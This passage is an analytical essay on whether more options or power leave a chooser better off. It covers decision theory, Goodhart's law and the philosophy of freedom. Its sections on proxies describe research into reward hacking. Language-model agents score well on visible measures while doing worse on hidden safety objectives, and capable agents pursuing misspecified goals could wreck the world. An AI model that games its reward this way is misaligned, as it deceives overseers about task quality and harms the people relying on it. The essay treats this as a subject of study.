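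Velleman argues that a new option can also change the options a person already had. If you invite someone to dinner, she can still spend the evening at home, but now she has to refuse you to do so. She may sensibly accept and still wish you had never asked. In a society obsessed with honour, a man who is free to fight a duel may have to fight or look like a coward, whereas nobody would think less of him for staying at home if he couldn't fight.

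Dworkin saw the same problem in prenatal testing. Once tests can detect a condition such as Down's syndrome and the law permits abortion, having a child with that condition becomes more a matter of choice, according to class notes from Pomona College. Other people may then hold parents responsible for having the child, even if those parents would have had the child anyway.

Velleman's own subject is the legal right to assisted dying. He assumes that patients never make mistakes about whether to die, which removes the usual worry about this right. He thinks some would still be worse off for having the right, because they could no longer go on living without having chosen to. Relatives might expect them to explain why they were still alive, and patients who depended on those relatives might rationally choose to die even though they would have been better off without the option. He grants that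 other patients would rightly welcome it, and doesn't conclude that no such right exists. His argument seems strong as an account of how the option could do harm, but it doesn't establish how often it would. That depends on how families behave and how many patients have good reason to want help dying.

### Hidden costs and the power to bind oneself

Defenders of the theorem about free options can answer that none of these options was free. The diner lost 2 to self-control because of the burger, the shopper spent time on the extra jams, and the ferry company lost 6 because it was able to give way.

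This saves the theorem, but it is a large concession. A developer can find out what she pays for her site by reading a contract. These other burdens depend on the holder's character and on what other people expect of her, so she couldn't discover them from a complete list of the things she can do. Having the same burger available doesn't burden a diner who dislikes meat. Someone who gains an option therefore can't assume that it is harmless just because nobody is charging her for it.

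The answer also risks becoming circular, like the definitions of power that Gallow warned about, unless we can identify the drawback of an extra option without first checking whether the holder ended up worse off. For the jams, we can time the tasting. For the ferry company, we can work out what the rival will do from the rival's own interests. The effort of self-control is harder to identify independently, because Gul and Pesendorfer infer it from the diner's ranking of menus, which it is supposed to explain. But they also use the numbers they infer to predict what she will order, so her order could show that those numbers are wrong.

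Another defence is that the power to remove options is itself an option. The ferry company did well because it could sign the contract, so perhaps it needed more power. To test this, we can compare four companies, each with all the powers of the one above it and one more.

| Power added | What the rival does | Company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting | Stays out | 10 |
| Giving way | Enters | 4 |
| Signing a contract that rules out giving way | Stays out | 10 |
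| Cancelling the contract at any time | Enters | 4 |

The defence is right that a company that can give way gains 6 from the power to sign a contract ruling that out. But the power to cancel the contract removes this gain, because everyone knows that the company would cancel as soon as the rival entered. A further power to make the contract uncancellable would restore it. So adding powers doesn't steadily improve the company's position, and a company that can only fight does as well as any of them. Ulysses could likewise have undone his commitment by ordering his crew to untie him, so he told them beforehand to ignore his orders.

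Even being able to refuse an option can be a burden. Velleman observes that asking someone whether she would like an invitation puts her in much the same position as inviting her. If the cashier could decide each morning whether to bring the key to work, the robbers could threaten him at home the night before to make him bring it.

When people can remove an option quietly and permanently, though, they usually don't need to give up power in general. Schmidt notes that an income lets you buy cigarettes, but it would be silly to reduce everyone's income for that reason when it makes more sense to deal with the cigarettes. This advice works for someone who knows in advance which of her options will cause trouble and can remove them.

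A ruler who can change any law may have no way to bind himself. Suppose a king wants to borrow 100 to drain a marsh, which would bring him 130, and the lenders want 110 back. He would gain 20 if he had to repay them. But he can cancel any debt by decree, and once he has the 130 he would rather keep it all, so nobody lends to him and the marsh isn't drained. He can't solve the problem by decreeing that he will always pay his debts, because he could repeal that decree too. He would be richer if a parliament took away his power to cancel debts, because lenders could then trust him to repay. He would also be richer if he had enough power to seize the 100 from the lenders, because he would no longer need their trust.

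## Power used on a mistaken judgement or for a different aim

The king did badly because lenders foresaw what he would do with his power. Extra options can also do harm when nobody else reacts to them. The landowner might build the high dam because she wrongly believes that it will spare the village, or because she knows that it won't and doesn't mind. The village floods in both cases, but a good survey would stop only the mistaken landowner. One who doesn't care about the village would use the survey to build a sounder dam.

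### The option that looks best

Even a careful chooser with the right aims tends to overrate the option she picks. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this tendency its name. Suppose she estimates the value of each option, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. An option is more likely to rank first if she has overestimated it, so the one she picks will, on average, be worth less than she estimated.

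If three options are all worth 0 and the errors in her estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, her highest estimate will average 0.85. With 30 such options, it will average about 2. She expects more from the longer list and still gets 0, but no other choice would have been better.

When the options differ in value, she can choose well and still be disappointed. The table gives results for three options worth −*d*, 0 and *d*. The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), a correction to the original paper, which had understated them because of a simulation error. The last column follows from the same assumptions.

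| Gap between options (*d*) | Chance of picking the best | Average disappointment | Average value of her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 2.95 |

Choosing at random would give her 0 on average in every row. With a gap of 1, she expects about 1.22 and gets only 0.68, which is still much better than choosing at random.

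Adding an option can leave a person worse off if it is harder to judge than the ones she already had. Suppose option A is certainly worth 1. Option B is worth 0, but her estimate of it is equally likely to fall anywhere from −3 to 3. If she takes her estimates at face value, she will choose B whenever she estimates it above 1, which happens a third of the time. In those cases she expects 2 on average but gets 0. Adding B therefore cuts the expected value of her choice from 1 to 2/3.

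More options like B make things worse. She keeps A only if none of them looks better, so with *k* of them her expected value is (2/3)ᵏ. That is 0.44 with two, 0.13 with five and less than 0.02 with ten. She could have ignored all of them without losing anything, but she didn't know that she should.

The remedy is to allow for error before choosing. Suppose she knows that options of this kind have an average value of *μ* and a standard deviation of *τ*, and that her estimate *y* has an error with a standard deviation of *s*. If both are normally distributed, Bayes' theorem gives a corrected estimate of

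*μ* + *b*(*y* − *μ*), where *b* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²).

The less reliable the estimate, the closer the correction brings it to the average. If *μ* is 0 and *τ* is 1, a rough estimate of 3, with *s* = 2, falls to 0.6, while a careful estimate of 2, with *s* = 0.5, falls to 1.6. So she should take the second option, even though its original estimate was lower. The correction can be large in practice. In *SAGE* (2026), which applies it to changes to an AI system's prompts, the measurement noise was greater than the real variation between the changes.

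If all her estimates are equally unreliable, the correction lowers her expectations without changing which option ranks first. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies companies that use experiments to choose between treatments, therefore separates overestimating the chosen treatment from regret at having missed a better one. It finds that the best correction depends on which problem the company wants to reduce.

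In the example with A and B, a chooser who knew that her estimates of B were pure noise would correct them all to 0 and keep A. If she only halved them, she would choose B a sixth of the time and get 5/6 on average, which is better than 2/3 but still worse than not having B. The proof about free options therefore holds even if her judgement is inaccurate, as long as she knows how inaccurate it is.

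That can be hard to know. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the starting assumptions, perhaps especially when somebody has picked out the best results. In the paper's 2026 version, the correction removed the bias on average across 10,000 simulated experiments, but it used the true average and spread of the effects. A person with an unfamiliar kind of power may have no comparable record to learn from.

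### Agreement, disagreement and reach

A chooser may judge every future perfectly by her own standard, but someone with different values may evaluate the result. The earlier table on POWER covered evaluators whose values were unrelated or exactly opposed to the chooser's. Most disagreements fall between these two cases.

Let there be *n* possible futures. The chooser gives each one a score *S*, and the evaluator gives it a value *V*. Both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between them is *r*, and each future is independent of the others. We can then write

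*V* = *rS* + √(1 − *r*²) · *Z*,

where *Z* is the part of the evaluator's value that has nothing to do with the chooser's score. She picks the future with the highest *S*. Since *S* carries no information about *Z*, the *Z* of the chosen future is 0 on average. Its expected value to the evaluator is therefore

E[*V*] = *r* × *m*ₙ,

where *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from the normal distribution.

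| Futures (*n*) | Expected score to the chooser (*m*ₙ) | Value if *r* = 0.5 | Value if *r* = 0 | Value if *r* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0 | −1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0 | −1.62 |

Greater reach magnifies agreement and disagreement alike. Where the two standards are unrelated, it makes no difference on average.

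The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of futures *n*, roughly like √(2 ln *n*), so beyond a certain point what the chooser wants matters more than how much she can do. If she has 100 futures to choose from and the correlation is 0.5, an evaluator would gain as much from raising the correlation to 0.65 as from giving her 1,000 futures. If he doesn't know the correlation, he can use its average. With an 80 per cent chance that it is 0.5 and a 20 per cent chance that it is −0.5, the average is 0.3, so he should still expect to gain from giving her more futures. But going from 10 futures to 1,000 also doubles the loss he should expect if the correlation is in fact −0.5.

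The same formula covers errors of judgement. If the chooser shares the evaluator's standard but her estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of *s*, the correlation between estimate and value is 1/√(1 + *s*²). With *s* = 1 and 100 futures, the future she picks looks worth 3.55 on average but is worth 1.77. That is half what she expected, but she still does far better than she would with only one future. This kind of error cannot make the correlation negative, so it reduces the benefit of reach without reversing it. Option B did harm because its estimate was much less reliable than A's, whereas here all the estimates are equally reliable. New powers may well resemble B, since people usually know less about what they have never been able to do.

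The column for *r* = 0 looks harmless only because the model starts from an average future. The present may be much better than average, because people have spent centuries arranging it to suit themselves. Suppose it is worth 2. A chooser with unrelated aims would replace it with a future worth 0 on average. A chooser with a correlation of 0.5 and 1,000 futures to pick from would replace it with one worth 1.62 on average, which is still a loss. She would need nearly 20,000 futures before the evaluator could expect to gain.

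Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) apply this point to machines in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. A robot with an untrained control system will probably fall over and lie there, doing little good or harm. An extremely capable robot that pursues an arbitrary goal may do more damage, because it is competent enough to rearrange the world into something nobody could live in.

They also prove that a designer must give a capable agent at least *D*/*p* bits of information about her values to keep the expected outcome above a chosen safety threshold. *p* is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that the agent could bring about any particular outcome, and *D* is larger when acceptable outcomes are rarer. If *D* is 2 and *p* is one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 2 billion bits. She must supply so much because most of the outcomes she might recommend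 will turn out to be unattainable, so she has to tell the agent about a great many alternatives.

This proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. That seems too pessimistic, because someone who learns that you dislike one famine can guess that you would dislike another. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes with the same value, but knowing one group's value still doesn't help predict any other's. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that good behaviour among familiar outcomes may not carry over to strange ones than as an estimate of how many bits a real designer would need.

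### Leaving something out

A correlation measured across ordinary futures may not hold in the extreme futures that a powerful chooser can reach. This often happens when the chooser pursues a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what somebody values. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. This is Goodhart's law, now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

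A proxy can fail because it leaves out something its designer values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who values several features of the world and a machine whose score covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so the machine eventually has to take them from the features the score omits. They prove that if the machine settles in a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level.

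In their example, a website's owner values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The site's value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The machine's score counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and none of the four can fall below 0.

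| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Machine's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The owner gains until the score reaches 10, then begins to lose. The last step raises the score by only 0.14, but she loses 1.86. Someone who compared the score with the total value early on would have seen them rise together, and might sensibly have concluded that the score was a good one.

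Her loss is modest here because diversity and well-being can't fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the machine will eventually bring total value below any level you name if two conditions hold. The first is that an omitted feature can fall far enough. The second is that the states that are both feasible and worth at least a given amount always form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The result applies to a machine that pursues a fixed score indefinitely. It is no reason to think that a little optimisation does harm, and in the example a little helps.

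One proposed remedy is to forbid the machine from changing anything the score omits. Every gain in the score is then a real gain. But the website has no spare resources at the start, so it couldn't improve from 16 to 20 without giving up some diversity and well-being.

Another remedy is to revise the score as circumstances change. The owner can begin with revenue and engagement, the features that would add the most value for the resources they use, and stop the machine when all four features reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of supervision works if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the owner to respond, and lets her change the score or switch it off. A machine with a longer reach may be less likely to meet these conditions.

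### Rare but enormous mistakes

Even a score that leaves nothing out can fail if its errors are occasionally enormous. Suppose a chooser shares the evaluator's standard and judges 999 futures in 1,000 perfectly. She overrates the rest by huge amounts, which vary so much that the largest error determines which of them she picks. The more futures she considers, the more likely she is to encounter an overrated one.

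| Futures | No errors | Overrated futures are average | Overrated futures are all worth −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.27 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.19 | −11.45 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.00 | −20.00 |

She does quite well despite her errors when she chooses among 100 futures, but among 10,000 she almost certainly picks one because she has misjudged it. If her mistakes are unrelated to value, she then does no better than choosing at random. If her mistakes tend to make terrible futures look good, a wide search is disastrous.

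Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is an independent error, and study the expected *V* when *U* is very high. If *X* has a sufficiently heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are common enough, the expected *V* falls back to its ordinary average. If the tail is light enough and *V* has no upper limit, the expected *V* rises without limit. Normal errors have light tails, which is why the expected value in the earlier formula kept rising with reach.

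A high correlation between a score and the true value gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) derive a rough rule that selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/*r*² − 1), where *r* is the correlation, may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, this means selecting at least about the top half. Selecting only the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. They also show that if the largest errors occur where the true value is lowest, pursuing the score can do unlimited harm, even if the error averages zero at every level of true value.

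*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that these results depend on how the errors relate to what the chooser is trying to achieve. If true value and error are both normally distributed, value keeps rising with the score even when value and error are correlated, provided that value varies more than error does. But the paper also gives an example with heavy-tailed errors in which large errors tend to accompany low values. In that example, the expected value falls towards its minimum as the score rises, and it falls faster when the tail of the errors is lighter. You therefore can't predict how much harm to expect from the weight of the tail alone.

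### Experiments on proxies

AI researchers can test these ideas because they often train a *reward model*, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and use it to choose or improve a system's answers. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as this optimization gets stronger. They used one reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimized a system's answers more strongly for the imitations' scores, the answers' scores from the original model rose at first and then fell.

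In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for the heavy tails that would make such failures severe. They had a small language model generate 16,000 pieces of text, and a reward model's scores for them looked approximately normal. A search for text with unusually high scores also found little that the system could have exploited. These results were mildly reassuring, but light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors in them are light-tailed, and they thought the errors probably weren't independent of true value.

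The newest experiments ask how much selection a given amount of information can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as choosing among independent draws from a normal distribution, as in the formula for *r* and *m*ₙ. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the answers' true values, *M* the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and *p* the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Let *K* measure how far selection moves the system from its original behaviour. They prove that the average gain can't exceed

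*σ* √(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*)).

Taking the best of 8,192 answers gives a *K* of about 8, which allows a gain of up to 4*σ*. But if one answer in 100 is relevant, a proxy trained on 600 comparisons can't support a gain of more than 2.3*σ*, however many answers the system searches. Extra power doesn't help a chooser who knows too little to use it. With 300,000 comparisons, five hundred times as many, the limit rises only to 4.2*σ*.

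To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) as the judge. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and measured the highest true reward that each proxy could deliver on 128 new questions. A curve based on √(ln *M*) explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in these maximum rewards. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in *M* explained only 57 per cent. The curve still fitted well when random noise had changed about a third of the comparisons.

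The evidence that gains grow slowly with data is strong, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln *M* fitted about as well, and slightly better when the comparisons were noisy. The judge was also another model, so the experiment doesn't show how the proxies would have done by real people's standards. The theorem only limits the possible gain, so it doesn't predict when a system that keeps pursuing its proxy will start to do harm.

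Other recent work finds that more training doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models, without any training on the tasks, scored high on the measure they could see but did worse on hidden safety objectives. Further trial-and-error training did not correct this. Deng, Huang and colleagues had more success in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) by restricting how training could change a model. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, the restriction delayed shortcuts and better preserved the model's ability to do the task. That fits Marklund and colleagues' proof that even a poor proxy can improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are suitably limited, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law".

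### Mistaking the means for the end

Power itself can become a proxy for the aim it was meant to serve. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose score includes a small reward for reaching a position that is useful only as a step towards something else. Suppose a woman can save for 1,000 days, spend the money on something worth 100, and then start again. Repeating this gives her about 0.1 a day. Now suppose her score also includes 0.2 for every day she has the full sum in the bank. She now scores highest by saving up once and never spending the money, so the evaluator, who values only what it could buy, gets nothing.

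The mistake is easy to make because having the money is a good sign that she will soon get something worthwhile. It stops being a good sign once she wants the money for its own sake.

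## Whether having a choice is valuable in itself

Having a choice may be worth wanting for its own sake, even though money seems not to be. Many people would rather choose a job than have someone assign them the same job. If they are right, more power over the future can be good even when the outcome stays the same.

Standard economic theory gives no value to having a choice in itself. As Sen (1987) points out in *Freedom of Choice*, the theory implies that a shopper would be exactly as well off if you took away everything she could afford except what she was going to buy. The proof about free options likewise gives no value to an option the chooser would never take. Sen replies that the shopper has clearly lost some freedom. Whether the loss makes her life worse and how much it should count when we judge a society are separate questions.

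### Fasting and starving

Suppose two people go without food, one because he is fasting and the other because he has nothing to eat. Only the person fasting is giving something up, since he has plenty of food at home. If a thief stole that food, the person fasting would lose the ability to fast, even though he had no intention of eating.

Sen suggests two ways to describe the loss. Choosing may be a valuable activity in its own right, or the option may change with the menu, as the last apple in the bowl did. He writes *x*/*S* for choosing *x* from the menu *S*. He regards the difference between the two as mainly formal.

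In this notation, the landowner's gain from her new options becomes

*V*(*c*(*A* ∪ *B*)/(*A* ∪ *B*)) − *V*(*c*(*A*)/*A*),

which can be positive even if she plants trees both times. It can also be negative, as it was for Dworkin's parents, who had to answer for a decision that earlier parents never faced.

The example of the fasting man shows that some options matter even if nobody takes them, but not that every option does. His fast depends on having food he could eat, whereas being able to take up the trombone would add nothing to it.

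Sen's *capability approach* is selective in this way. It starts from *functionings*, the things a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished or moving about freely. A person's *capability* is the range of combinations of functionings she could achieve. Two people with identical bicycles differ in capability if a disability prevents one of them from riding. Capability is therefore a kind of reach, described by the lives a person could lead.

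The approach can change how countries compare. In 1984, South Africa had an income per person of $2,340 and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had an income per person of $360 and a life expectancy of 70 years. Life expectancy measures what people achieve, but Sen treats it as a guide to their freedom because nearly everyone who can live longer does. Since nearly everyone uses the ability to live longer, we can't use these figures to judge whether having it is valuable apart from using it.

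### Autonomy and freedom as such

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people need an adequate range of options to live autonomously, that is, to shape their own lives. He imagined a man who falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there, with enough to eat but nothing to decide except when to sleep or whether to scratch his ear. He also imagined a woman on a small island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her, so that all her choices are about staying alive. In Raz's view, neither of them lives autonomously, even though they make choices all day.

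This is a good argument for having plenty of choice but a poor one for always having more, because once a person has an adequate range of options, another may add nothing to her autonomy. Raz also thought autonomy was valuable only when people used it to pursue something worthwhile, so he would see no value in a landowner's autonomous decision to drown a village.

The philosopher Ian Carter makes a broader claim. In Carter (2021), in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview about his work, he says that freedom is valuable "as such", over and above the value of the particular things a person is free to do. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, sets out four arguments from Carter's earlier book:

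- A newly released prisoner is glad to be free, even if he has nothing particular in mind to do.
- Freedom is useful to people who don't yet know what they will want, and to societies that want to discover the truth.
- A liberal state should stay neutral between ways of life, so it can't pick out certain freedoms as the ones worth having.
- Freedom is part of autonomy, because nobody can take a risk, make a compromise or stick to a principle without alternatives.

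These arguments don't all show that freedom is good in itself. Money is also valuable to people who have no particular purchase in mind, but only because they expect to buy something eventually. Freedom is useful to people who are unsure what they will want, but this is option value again, which depends on better outcomes later. The prisoner may be glad because he expects to use his freedom, and a state might have to be neutral between freedoms even if they were all worthless. The argument from autonomy is the most convincing, because it makes having alternatives part of something valuable instead of a means to it.

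Cote develops a similar argument from responsibility. Taking your partner away for a romantic weekend shows love if you could have gone fishing with friends instead, but not if you go because someone is pointing a gun at you, however pleasant the weekend. You had an alternative in both cases, since you could have let the gunman shoot you. But an alternative gives your choice its meaning only if it is good enough that other people could reasonably hold you responsible for turning it down.

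### Why three reasonable rules lead to counting

Anyone who thinks freedom is good in itself will want to know which of two option sets offers more of it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for such a ranking:

- Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom of choice, because neither offers any choice.
- A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
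- If you add the same new option to two sets that both lack it, their ranking stays the same.

Each axiom sounds sensible. But if there are finitely many options and the ranking is consistent, the axioms together imply that one set offers at least as much freedom as another if and only if it has at least as many options.

To see why, take four options, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. By the first axiom, {*x*} ranks equal to {*z*}, so adding *y* to both makes {*x*, *y*} equal to {*z*, *y*}. {*y*} also ranks equal to {*w*}, so adding *z* to both makes {*z*, *y*} equal to {*z*, *w*}. So {*x*, *y*} equals {*z*, *w*}, and the same steps work for any two pairs. By the second axiom, {*x*, *y*} ranks above {*x*}. Adding *z* to both puts {*x*, *y*, *z*} above {*x*, *z*}, and therefore above every other pair. Repeating the argument covers sets of any size.

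Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting options "naive", and they later gave up some of their axioms because of what they implied. Sen objected that three terrible options are not as good as three excellent ones. If freedom is measured by counting options, a condemned man who can choose between hanging, poison and a firing squad has as much freedom as a graduate who can choose between three careers she would love.

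Someone who cares about outcomes as well as freedom can partly answer this by saying that the condemned man has as much freedom as the graduate but is far worse off, because all his options are terrible. Counting options is harder to defend when the outcome stays the same. Suppose a woman has one job open to her, which she likes, and then also gains the right to choose hanging, poison or a firing squad. She takes the job either way. If freedom is good in itself and counting options measures it, going from one option to four has made her much better off, which is hard to believe.

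Other critics reject the first axiom. Sen thought that someone forced to walk home normally, as she would have done anyway, is freer than someone forced to hop home on one leg. Cote answers that she goes home more *voluntarily*, but is no freer to choose how. Hillel Steiner measures freedom by dividing the number of things a person can do by that number plus the number of things other people prevent him from doing. So a man with one possible action scores 1/5 if others prevent four more and 1/10 if they prevent nine. Cote finds this hard to accept, because two slaves with no choice about anything seem equally unfree, even if others prevent one of them from doing more things. The axiom therefore survives both objections if we want to measure choice.

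### Leaving out the bad options

One way to improve on counting is to leave out options that nobody would want. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982 that an option should count only if some reasonable person could prefer it to the others. In 1998, Pattanaik and Xu formalized this idea with a rule that counts the options at least one reasonable person would rank first in the set.

This rule gives the right answer for the woman with the job, since no reasonable person would rank an execution above it. But under the same rule the condemned man has three options, because reasonable people might disagree about the least bad way to die. Cote also points out that adding a very good option can reduce the count. Suppose a tenant can choose between three decent flats, each of which some reasonable person would prefer. If a house then becomes available that every reasonable person would prefer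 to all three, her count falls from 3 to 1.

The rule is flawed because it compares each option only with the others in the same set. Cote instead uses a fixed standard, asking whether an option is good enough that we could always hold someone responsible for passing it up.

| Option set | All options | Options some reasonable person would rank first | Good-enough options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three excellent careers | 3 | 3 | 3 |
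| Three methods of execution | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A good job and three methods of execution | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Three decent flats | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Three decent flats and a better house | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The last column fits most people's judgements best, although Cote also lets bad options count for a little. But somebody has to decide which options are good enough, just as somebody had to decide who is reasonable. Cote relies on the standards by which people in a society actually blame and excuse each other. He concludes that the quality of the options affects the *value* of a person's freedom but not how much of it she has.

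### Measuring variety

Counting also ignores how similar the options are. A car and a bus seem to offer more choice than two cars. In *A Theory of Diversity* (2002), Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe measure the variety of a set by giving each relevant attribute a weight and adding up the weights of the attributes that at least one option has.

Suppose each type of vehicle has a weight of 4 and each colour a weight of 1. A red car and a blue car together score 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, while a red car and a red bus score 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. This breaks the third axiom, because a blue car and a red bus each score 5 alone, but adding a red car to each makes the set with the bus more diverse.

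If we swap the weights, giving colour 4 and type of vehicle 1, the two cars score 9 and the car and the bus score 6. The formula doesn't determine which weights to use. Most people would give more weight to the type of vehicle because it makes more difference to where and how they can travel, but that is a judgement about what is worth having. Variety alone doesn't solve the problem of terrible options either, since hanging, poison and a firing squad are very different from one another.

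Carter thinks that bringing values into a measure of freedom defeats its purpose. If a person is freer whenever her options are more valuable, we could just talk about the value of her options instead of her freedom. His own measure is physical and depends roughly on how much space and time a person's possible actions and their foreseeable effects would take up. He expects varied actions to score higher than similar ones, since similar actions overlap more. As Cote explains, the measure also implies that someone who can start an avalanche by clapping her hands is freer in that respect than someone who can't.

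Sugden objected that any way of measuring action depends on some view about what matters. Carter replies that we may have ethical reasons for adopting a measure whose definition contains no ethical terms. That seems right, but then it is harder to see why having more of what he measures should be good in itself. The landowner's high dam would flood more of the valley than the low one, so on his measure the option to build it would presumably add more to her freedom. If she would never build it, it is hard to see how the extra freedom benefits her.

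### States, humanity and artificial agents

Cote notes that claims about freedom can be about groups as well as individuals, so it makes sense to talk about the freedom of a state or of humanity. But the arguments for valuing freedom in itself are harder to apply to groups. The formal literature, as Bervoets describes it, concerns individuals facing sets of options. Raz was writing about people with lives to lead, and Cote about people who love, make contracts and blame each other.

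When Carter discusses a group's total freedom, he means the sum of its members' freedom. Steiner held that this total never changes, so one person can gain freedom only if others lose the same amount. Carter disagrees because he thinks the total depends on property rights, scarcity and how willing people are to cooperate. He also thinks equal freedom isn't enough, since people could be equally free while all having very little freedom.

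On this view, a state that gains the ability to resettle whole cities has more power, but its people may have less freedom. Showing that the state's new power is good in itself would require a separate argument that the autonomy of states matters. The same is true of an artificial agent, since having many options doesn't show that it has a life of its own to lead.

### How much freedom is worth

Someone who values freedom in itself still has to decide what to give up for it. Let *F* be the amount of freedom a set offers and *λ* the value of one unit. The total value of a situation is then

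*V*(outcome) + *λF*(option set).

Suppose a student can choose among eight careers and would pick one worth 60, while a wise adviser would assign her one worth 70 and leave her no choice. She should keep the choice only if the extra freedom is worth more than 10. If freedom is measured by the number of options, *F*, she has seven more by choosing for herself, so the value of each additional option, *λ*, must be above 10/7, or about 1.43.

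But Pattanaik and Xu's axioms only rank the sets of options, so they fit log₂ of the number of options as well as the number itself. Which one we use greatly affects how much further freedom is worth. Suppose that going from 1 career to 8 is worth 10. Going from 8 to 64 is then worth another 80 if we count options, but only another 10 if we use the logarithm. Carter observes that economists are generally happier with rankings like this, whereas theories of justice require a measure of how much more freedom one person has than another. His physical measure is meant to provide this, but it doesn't determine how much a unit of freedom is worth.

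In *Ranking Opportunity Sets*, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994) rank sets of options by both a person's preferences and her freedom of choice. They study quasi-orderings, which are consistent rankings that may leave some pairs of sets unranked. For example, one set might rank above another only if its best option is at least as good, it offers at least as much freedom, and it is better in at least one of these respects. This rule leaves the student's two options unranked, because choosing for herself gives her more freedom but letting the adviser choose gives her a better career.

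Giving either outcomes or freedom absolute priority would settle her case, but both approaches have serious drawbacks. If outcomes always come first, freedom matters only when outcomes are equally good, while putting freedom first means she should prefer a choice between two miserable careers to a single excellent one. Cote argues that even people's rights can't have absolute priority over their welfare, because such a view undermines its own motivation once the consequences of actions are uncertain.

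Freedom may also need to be weighed against more than one other value. Des Gasper and Irene van Staveren argue that Sen stretches the idea of freedom too far, and they use women's caregiving to show that other values matter too. A daughter who looks after her father may have fewer options than her brother, but counting her options leaves out the value of the care she gives.

We also can't easily infer from people's behavior how much they value having a choice. The 202 Philippine savers who put their money in a locked account evidently thought the benefit was worth the loss of choice. The 508 customers who turned the account down may have valued their freedom more, but they may also have expected to need the cash.

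## Whether survival keeps humanity's options open

Human extinction would remove more options than any other loss. The arguments for valuing freedom in itself don't transfer easily to a whole species, so the value of those options depends mostly on what people would have done with them. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that people agree less about why extinction would be bad than about whether it would be. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly, and the key difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them.

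Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, uses "antinatalism" for the view that extinction would be better than survival, and is confident that only a few theorists hold it. Many more people are unsure how the future will go. Survival may appeal to them because their descendants could decide later whether humanity should continue.

### What humanity's potential is

In an influential 2013 definition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an *existential catastrophe* as either the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a permanent and drastic failure of that life to achieve its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also defines existential catastrophe by the loss of potential. Ord takes humanity's long-term potential to be the set of all futures still open to it, including those it could reach only with technology not yet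 invented.

Potential, in Ord's sense, is the set of futures humanity could reach. He doesn't settle how to value it, but in a note he suggests two possibilities, the value of the best future in the set or the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. The second, like POWER, assumes an ideal chooser. Neither measures how well the future is likely to go given the people who will actually be choosing.

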